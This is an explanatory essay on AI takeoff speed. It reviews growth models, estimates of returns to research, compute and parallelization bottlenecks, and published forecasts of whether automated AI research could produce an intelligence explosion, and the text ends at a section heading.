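In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population. Thorstad notes that the population would have become infinite in 2026 if that growth had continued. Growth did accelerate, and the population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. But it then slowed, and the projections Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

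Bostrom says his equation would fail as the system approached the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity of intelligence to become infinite. He treats the asymptote as a date by which some factor missing from the model must take over. The curve could still be accurate over a very large range before then.

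Some measures could become infinite without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works between mistakes. If the system becomes perfectly reliable at some task, that time is infinite, but the success rate has only reached 100%, and the system may still be bad at everything else.

The choice of measure can also change the apparent shape of growth. Chess ratings measure playing strength on a logarithmic scale, so when a program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially. A logarithmic scale can turn an exponential into a straight line, but it can't remove a vertical asymptote, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

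### When growth reaches an asymptote

Economists often model this kind of feedback as d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵐ, where *A* is AI capability and *k* is a constant. Growth is exponential if the exponent *m* is 1, slower if it is below 1, and hyperbolic if it is above 1. In this family of equations, anything faster than exponential has an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the family, using the more general equation

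d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*),

where *f* can be any function that stays positive. If capability grows at the rate *f*(*A*), then a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level *A*₀ all the way to infinity gives

*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to ∞.

If this integral is finite, capability has a vertical asymptote at time *t*\*. If it is infinite, capability may grow enormously but stays finite on every date. The table applies this test to three functions, starting from *A* = 2 and using natural logarithms.

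| Growth rate *f*(*A*) | Time from 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | 16 to 32 | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | never reaches it |
| *A* log *A* | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | never reaches it |
| *A*² | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but so slowly that the total time for all the doublings is infinite, just as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … eventually exceeds any number. This growth is eventually faster than any exponential. At intervals of 0.69, *A* goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, each value the square of the one before.

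Ord suggests that *A* log *A* might arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one gets slightly more done as that number grows, in proportion to log *A*. He concedes that this case is narrow and would disappear if new ideas became even a little harder to find.

His paper writes *r* for the exponent that appears above as *m*. In the model he discusses, research labour *L* improves software efficiency *A* according to

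d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β),

where δ is a constant, λ is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is higher when ideas get harder to find faster. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware *C*, then *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this into the equation gives *A* the exponent 1 + λ − β.

From here on, *r* instead means the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is λ/β in Ord's symbols. Dividing both sides of his equation by *A* shows that efficiency's percentage growth rate is proportional to *L*^λ/*A*^β. For efficiency and research effort to both grow at steady rates, this ratio must stay constant. Each doubling of effort multiplies the numerator by 2^λ, so efficiency must double λ/β times to multiply the denominator by the same amount.

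The two numbers usually differ, but they pass 1 together.

| λ | β | Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β | *r* = λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which means that extra research labour more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In this model, growth is then hyperbolic.

### Generation time

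Somebody has to build an improved system before it can help produce the next one, but all the equations so far leave out this delay. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the "generation time", and shows that it determines whether an asymptote is possible.

If capability *A* starts at 1 and grows continuously at rate *A*², it reaches infinity at time 1. If *A*² is instead added at the end of each generation, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and so on. This growth is still very fast, but if a generation takes one unit of time, capability has only reached 2 at time 1.

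Each generation adds a finite amount, so infinite growth in a finite period would require infinitely many generations. If every generation took at least a day, a year could hold at most 365 of them, and their gains would add up to a finite number. The same holds for any minimum generation time, however short, so the generation time has to approach zero.

The time per generation also has to approach zero quickly enough. Generations that each take half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's calculation from 1996, add up to a finite time, whereas generations of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not. Ord proves that there is an asymptote exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and capability has no upper limit. The size of each gain hardly matters. Gains of 1 per generation are enough if the generations shorten quickly, and larger gains can't make up for generations that shorten too slowly.

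Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around its own model, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and would soon run out of gains. Better training methods take months to produce gains, partly because training runs are long, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

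He therefore finds a different course plausible, in which progress starts out exponential, at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate, until capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

While AI progress is accelerating, it would be hard to tell how far the acceleration will go. Ord points out that if capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued indefinitely, there would be no asymptote. A forecaster who saw only those three months might fit a hyperbola and predict a date for one. Ord suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

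Takeoff could be fast by any of the three definitions even without an asymptote. Under ordinary exponential growth, if capability doubled every day, it would grow a thousandfold in ten days. In a case Ord gives, the curve keeps its shape but AI makes research ten times faster, so society has one year to deal with a decade's worth of progress.

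## Why takeoff might be fast

AI will speed up research only if the extra work it contributes outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Bostrom models a system's rate of improvement as the design effort going into it, which he calls optimisation power, divided by its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve.

Bostrom expects optimisation power, the effort put into improving the system, to rise in two stages. At first people supply nearly all of it, and they supply more as the system's promise attracts money and staff. Once the system drives most of its own improvement, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next, so optimisation power might jump. A human research field grows only as fast as it can recruit and train people, whereas an AI workforce grows whenever the software improves or its owner adds more chips.

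Recalcitrance is harder to predict. Bostrom thinks it could be low around the human level, for example if a project lacks only one key insight. He also points out that a machine able to read with understanding could quickly absorb the world's written knowledge. Developers have largely used up that opportunity, since today's models train on enormous amounts of text long before they can replace a researcher.

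The ratio can't predict the speed of takeoff by itself, because it can fit any course of progress if we choose a suitable value for recalcitrance. The case for a fast takeoff therefore needs separate evidence about how hard the improvements will be.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence that takeoff might be fast. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a similar structure. Yet humans have developed farming and gone to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done neither. If such a small biological change made such a large difference in ability, a few improvements to an AI system, or a modest increase in its size, might do so too.

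Christiano replied in the 2018 essay that proposed his test of economic doublings. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to pass on culture, so it could easily have missed simple improvements in those abilities. Humans have a much less dramatic advantage, he says, at the tasks chimpanzees did evolve to do. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately train their systems to do useful work. They should find the simple improvements as they go, so AI systems that are mediocre researchers should appear before brilliant ones.

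Christiano's reply greatly weakens the argument, but it could still hold if developers, too, are neglecting something. They train systems on what they can measure, so if some ability matters greatly to research but no test captures it, a small change could still have a large effect. Culture also complicates the comparison. A person who grew up without language or anyone to learn from would not reach the Moon either, so part of the gap comes from knowledge people accumulated over thousands of generations. AI systems already start with much of that knowledge.

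### Speed, copies and spare chips

Machines also have advantages that need no new insight, and speed is the most obvious. Bostrom notes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a neuron's firing and a processor's cycle do different amounts of work, but it suggests that machines could think much faster than brains.

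According to Ord, the argument that faster machines would speed up their own improvement goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who modelled it in 1985, eleven years before Yudkowsky's version. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that infinitely many generations of machines could fit into a finite time even if computing speed did not grow exponentially. It is enough for machines of the *n*th generation to be *n*² times as fast as the first.

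Copying may matter more than speed. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, but once a company has trained an AI researcher, it can run as many copies as its chips allow. If the software arrives late, there will already be enough chips to run it in huge numbers, a surplus Bostrom calls a hardware overhang.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) every day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers at leading companies. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

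The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, and a company that devoted all of that to research would have none left for its customers. But even a hundredth of the lowest figure is 20,000 researchers.

The AI workforce would then grow quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. For example, text from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and within three years a better model cost about $0.04. The compute available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI workers by about 25 each year.

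The number of human researchers, adjusted for their effectiveness, grows by at most 4% a year. A 25-fold increase in a year is 2,400% growth, or 600 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25-fold is probably too low, because developers could use some of the gains to make each AI worker smarter. Anthropic's informal estimate of the gains from post-training would raise the figure to 75-fold.

This growth adds little to total research effort until AI's contribution approaches that of humans. If human effort stays at 1 and AI's contribution grows 25-fold a year, total effort is 1.04 a year before AI matches humans, 2 when it does, 26 a year later, and 626 a year after that.

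### From research effort to progress

A 25-fold increase in effort would not make progress 25 times faster, because researchers duplicate one another's work and the easiest ideas go first. The equation that relates research labour *L* to software efficiency *A* allows for both. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β).

The constant δ is each researcher's productivity. It sets the overall pace but doesn't affect whether progress speeds up or slows down. Duplicated work, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect", lowers λ. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. Scarcer ideas, the "fishing-out effect", raise β. With a fixed team and a β of 0.4, each doubling of *A* divides its percentage growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.32.

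When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce doubles too, and divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates only when *r* = λ/β is above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for when AI systems alone are enough to keep progress accelerating, with no growth in human labour or compute from outside.

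With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, *r* is 1.5. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 ÷ 1.32, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If β is 0.75 instead, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes six months in both cases and in the one between them.

| | *r* = 1.5 (β = 0.4) | *r* = 1 (β = 0.6) | *r* = 0.8 (β = 0.75) |
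|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 5.2 | 6 | 6.7 |
| Fifth | 3.4 | 6 | 9.1 |
| Tenth | 1.7 | 6 | 15.3 |
| Total for ten doublings | 35 | 60 | 100 |
| Total for all doublings | 46 | no limit | no limit |

In the first column, infinitely many doublings would fit within about 46 months. Some physical or practical limit would stop the process before then, but software would already have improved a thousandfold in under three years. In the last column, the same improvement takes a little over eight years. Progress slows when *r* is below 1, but it doesn't stop.

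### A burst without an explosion

The table leaves out the jump in speed when AI takes over the research. If a company's human researchers are replaced by an AI workforce a thousand times as large, and λ is 0.6, the pace of progress immediately rises by a factor of 1,000^0.6, or about 63. The six-month doubling time shrinks to about three days. Even with *r* at 0.8, where each doubling takes longer than the last, software would go through ten doublings and become a thousand times as efficient in around seven weeks. An *r* below 1 means the acceleration can't sustain itself, but takeoff could still be fast.

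The weak point is the assumption that λ stays at 0.6 however many researchers there are. Under that assumption, the equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any length of time. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) reply that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries have to come before others.

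Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects to the standard growth models in general, because more researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. It still concludes that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but it disputes the usual evidence for one, which extrapolates from much smaller workforces.

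### Estimates of *r*

Nobody has observed AI doing all of its own research, so estimates of *r* use data from human researchers. The basic method compares how fast software efficiency has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If effort doubled twice while efficiency doubled three times, *r* would be 1.5.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that the feedback could plausibly overcome diminishing returns without additional chips. They also considered AI systems that shorten their own training, so that each generation takes less time to arrive than the last. Ord notes that they did not expect this to continue indefinitely. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that a software feedback loop would make progress accelerate.

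Ho and Whitfill produced the main estimates, which cover computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which systems learn from rewards). They measured research effort in each field by the number of papers and compared it with existing estimates of how quickly software had improved. Their central values of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, according to Chan and colleagues.

The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38, and progress would slow at either value.

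Paper counts are also a poor measure of research effort. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software improvement to compare with effort, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

As a check, Ho and Whitfill looked at research spending and staff at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled each year. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. Research input therefore doubled 1.66 times a year and efficiency 1.59 times, so *r*, the second figure divided by the first, is about 0.96. This method leaves out research done elsewhere, which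 OpenAI also benefits from. If that research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, counting it would raise the estimate.

Other errors probably push the estimates in different directions. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies were rapidly buying chips throughout the period. Some methods, including the transformer, bring large gains only at large scale, so part of the apparent improvement in software may come from more compute. That would make *r* too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use, which would make *r* too low. None of the central values above 1 accounts for a shortage of compute for experiments, and a simple correction by Ho and Whitfill brings all of them below 1.

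A company could settle some of this by experiment. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how many improvements each group finds.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast software would improve if the estimates were right. Averaging over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency.

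For progress to become ten times as fast, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total time is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

About a year and a half after full automation, AI companies would make as much progress in about five weeks as they now make in a year. This assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

The starting point is conservative in one respect, because the AI workforce begins at the pace of today's human researchers, with no initial speedup from millions of extra workers.

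The λ value of 1.40 is much less cautious. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, as if they helped one another more than they got in one another's way. Ord takes λ to be at most 1. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and say that the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, though they hope the ratio is still about right.

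Progress accelerates if the ratio of λ to β, *r*, is high enough, at a speed that depends on the difference between them. If λ is 0.6 and *r* is still about 1.39, β is 0.43 and the difference is only 0.17. Progress then takes about three years to become ten times as fast. That could still be a fast takeoff, but a government would have twice as long to react.

The calculation also requires software to have enough room to improve. Nine doublings are a 512-fold gain, and *r* must fall below 1 at some point as software approaches physical limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, very roughly, that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does. They compare an estimate of the computation a person uses to learn over a lifetime with an estimate for training a future model, which they suppose to be as capable as a person. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings.

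They expect the limit to be well above human efficiency, partly because brains have so little data to learn from. If the best balance between network size and training data were the same for brains as for AI models, a human brain would need about 10,000 times more data than a lifetime provides. This doesn't establish that researchers can find the better methods, but it gives little reason to expect the room for improvement to run out after two or three doublings.

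### More researchers or better ones

In these models, AI improves because the same AI researcher costs less to run, so more copies can run. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and says the models leave out the intelligence explosion itself, which Good described as machines becoming cleverer.

Having more people is a poor substitute for ability in some kinds of work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team in which four strong players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted.

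This could make takeoff faster than the equation predicts. Developers can run more copies or build a smarter model, and will presumably choose whichever helps more. Ord therefore thinks the efficiency model is something of a lower bound. But greater intelligence may be harder to obtain. Ho and Whitfill think AI's intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than the efficiency of its software, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower *r*.

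*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models two kinds of AI progress separately. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is the research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Greater efficiency is like having more automated researchers, while greater capability lets them do new kinds of work. If AI could do only half of the tasks, people would still have to do the other half, even if AI became a thousand times more efficient.

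### Loops that include hardware

All the doubling times so far assume a fixed stock of chips, which makes acceleration harder. In the example with *r* = 0.8, each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce, which is slightly too little to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the company's compute also rose by 19% with each doubling, the workforce would grow 2.38-fold and progress would hold steady, and if compute rose by more than that, progress would accelerate.

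AI could bring about such an increase by designing better chips, or by earning money that pays for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both routes in a model of the whole economy. In the model, research in one sector raises productivity in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A software loop too weak to cause explosive growth alone can therefore still contribute to it.

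The column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector, including manufacturing and services, would be enough for explosive growth. Hardware research matters most because its returns have historically diminished much less than those of other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

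In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation everywhere else lead to a singularity within six years, meaning that the model's output becomes infinite. The 13% threshold and the six-year figure both assume that the tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues believe such bottlenecks are important in reality, but find that AI could overcome them by taking over new tasks quickly enough.

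Explosive growth can also start slowly. When the feedback loops are barely strong enough to cause it, output in the model may take many decades to accelerate sharply.

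## Why takeoff might be slow, or fizzle out

An AI workforce of millions would still need chips to test its ideas. The equation behind *r*, the returns to research effort, omits chips because it includes only research labour as an input. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same equation to argue that rapid acceleration is possible, but acknowledges that experiments, some of them very large, will probably matter too.

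### Compute for experiments

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, compute and research labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits research. At 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

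Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips, *K*, and AI multiplies its research labour, *L*. A standard formula for the resulting research effort, if the two inputs start out equally important, is

*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The table starts with *K*, *L* and *F* all equal to 1 and shows what happens to *F* as labour grows.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
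|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 3,200 | no limit |

The estimate of 0.7 is for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, which used the figure to argue that a shortage of compute could soon end an acceleration driven by software. But AI companies differ from manufacturers, and Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research.

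Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute can substitute for people. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If compute can easily stand in for people, companies should have moved heavily towards it, and they did. For every 1% that wages rose relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose by about 2.58%. This gives a σ of 2.58, so on this baseline estimate a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

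However, researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, which replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. This estimate gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would put AI research in the top row of the table.

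The two estimates differ because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute as its price fell, which is a sign that compute can substitute for researchers. But models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, so the same shift in spending suggests that companies can't replace those experiments with more researchers.

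If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires *r* to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress could accelerate indefinitely only if ideas got easier to find, in which case human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves. If σ is exactly 1, *r* has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research spending. In an online comment, Whitfill cites a press report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. On those figures, labour's share is 41%, so *r* would have to exceed 2.4. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9.

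Neither estimate of σ is solid. Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The baseline estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moves σ below the threshold of 1, although 0.89 is too close to 1 to distinguish statistically.

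Because the data is so thin, people also argue from history. One commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* points out that compute for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while human research effort grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were strong complements, labour should now be so scarce relative to compute that more chips are nearly useless, yet companies keep buying them. Davidson accepts this as an argument about raw compute, but thinks it is weaker against the claim that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck, because the number of those a company can run has changed far less.

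The same commenter imagines a company with OpenAI's chips whose employees think ten times more slowly and are no better than OpenAI's average. This company would surely make much slower progress, so the commenter asks why the benefits of faster and better researchers should stop at exactly OpenAI's current level. Davidson replies that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, whereas real researchers constantly ask for more. But he also thinks even slow researchers could use extra chips, for example by automatically trying out many designs at full size, and he calls this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version.

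The most promising way round the bottleneck is to learn more from small experiments. A company that can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A fixed ratio wouldn't affect whether there is an explosion, but continued improvement could, because AI researchers would be able to run more and more useful experiments without new chips. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and they call the evidence on compute mixed.

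*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* objects that σ describes how inputs combine at one moment, while an explosion is a feedback loop over time. Better algorithms might let next year's researchers run today's experiments on fewer chips. This helps less if frontier models use the same algorithms and experiments have to keep up with those models.

σ may not stay constant either. Whitfill suggests that it could start above 1 and fall as the AI workforce grows, so that progress accelerates for a while and then fizzles out. This might happen if AI researchers first found all the improvements that cleverness and small tests could reveal, and the remaining ideas needed enormous experiments.

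### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 90 days' worth of the work. Even if AI does its part instantly, ten days remain, so the project goes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms, where speeding up only nine-tenths of the component processes limits the gain to tenfold. The limit is a hundredfold if AI can speed up 99% of the work, and a thousandfold at 99.9%. The possible speedup over time therefore depends on how quickly the share AI can't speed up shrinks.

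Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, models this in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. AI does some research tasks and people do the rest, concentrating on fewer tasks as AI takes over more. Tasks can only partly replace one another. If they couldn't replace one another at all, automating 90% of them would raise research output at most tenfold, as in the 100-day project. With the partial substitution Tadepalli assumes (a σ of 0.61, here unrelated to experiments), the limit is about 370-fold.

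Research gets close to that ceiling only with a great deal of AI labour. If AI learned to do more tasks but did no more work per chip, the company would have to spread the same chips over more tasks. So an explosion requires fast enough improvement in both capability (the share of tasks AI can do) and efficiency (the work it does per chip).

Tadepalli defines the efficiency return as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, much like *r*. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same doubling of effort, and both returns have to exceed 1.

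He estimates that AI efficiency, the work AI gets out of a given amount of compute, has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency return is therefore only 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli measures capability using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes a little under half of the growth to software and the rest to compute. His estimate of the capability return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

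Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. The returns for efficiency and capability both exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the other 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose and on noisy data from before AI did much of the research.

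Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Estimates of that growth differ widely. One, based on what it costs to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, is 3.2-fold a year. Another comes from retraining older types of model with and without later innovations. By this estimate, nearly all the gains from 2012 to 2023 came from changes that help more at larger scale, and the improvement that doesn't depend on scale was only about 9% a year. At 9%, the efficiency return would be about 0.1. That is probably too pessimistic for companies that already work at very large scale, because they would still benefit from new methods that work only at that scale.

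The model leaves out compute for experiments, so the problem that Whitfill and Wu studied is in addition to Tadepalli's two conditions. In other ways, the model may make an explosion look less likely than it is. An AI system that became far better than any person at choosing what to research would count only as more efficient at that one task, although many forecasts of an explosion depend on this ability. The model also assumes that people always keep some of the tasks. If AI took over all of them, the human bottleneck would disappear, and Tadepalli says that a different model would be needed.

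### Steps that take time

Training runs at leading companies can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and adding researchers doesn't shorten them. But in their calculation of how progress could become ten times as fast, the ninth doubling of software quality takes only about two weeks, so the later doublings would have to happen without a new three-month run.

Chan and colleagues mention two workarounds. Developers can repeatedly improve the same model through post-training, and they can train more efficiently, so that a shorter run reaches the same level of ability. It is unclear how far either can go. Ord showed that a minimum time for each round rules out infinite growth, but takeoff could still be fast. If each round made software 4.8 times as efficient, four rounds in a year would make it about 500 times as efficient.

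Research can also be hard to divide among more workers. Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers work on it, the factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

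Many of the calculations in an AI experiment have to wait for earlier ones, and researchers can't avoid this by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models.

Trammell calls the means of dividing work and combining the results "parallelization technology", and one of his examples is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. Research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the workforce or the technology for using it. If a company's workforce grows tenfold in a year but it can usefully employ only three times as many researchers as before, its research effort triples.

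Whether there is an explosion then depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with the workforce, the usual result holds. If it lags behind the workforce but still improves faster than AI, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which of these cases is closest to the truth. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

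The estimates of *r* account for duplicated work through the exponent λ, but only at team sizes that have existed so far. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers the possibility that a growing AI workforce would do the easily divided tasks first, leaving each additional researcher with work that is harder to share.

AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. Copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's code and records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AIs replace people. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could address this by training the AIs to think differently from one another.

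*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that insights have to come one after another, so running more copies of an AI system doesn't produce them any sooner. But a system that thought 100 times faster than a person could get through a year of such thinking in under four days. Society would experience a fast takeoff, even if it was slow relative to the system's speed of thought. Faster thinking wouldn't shorten training runs, though.

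Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers already get round this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. AI agents can test many changes to AI systems in the same way. Physical experiments are slower, and although AI research needs few of them, agents working in biology may have to wait for cells to grow.

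A software explosion might produce systems that are brilliant at AI research but mediocre at chemistry, which would not be superintelligence. A commenter on Davidson's post expects AI at first to match the best experts where relevant data are plentiful and good novices where they are not. Davidson replies that AI systems will learn more from each example than people do, and could collect more data in under a year than an expert sees in a lifetime. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that they could also get more out of existing data. The disagreement is partly about whether such data would teach AI systems to recognise a promising idea at the edge of a field, which may take direct experience of the latest experiments.

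METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note by two of its researchers, gives several reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, and AI abilities that are useful only for research. The researchers don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Many small innovations

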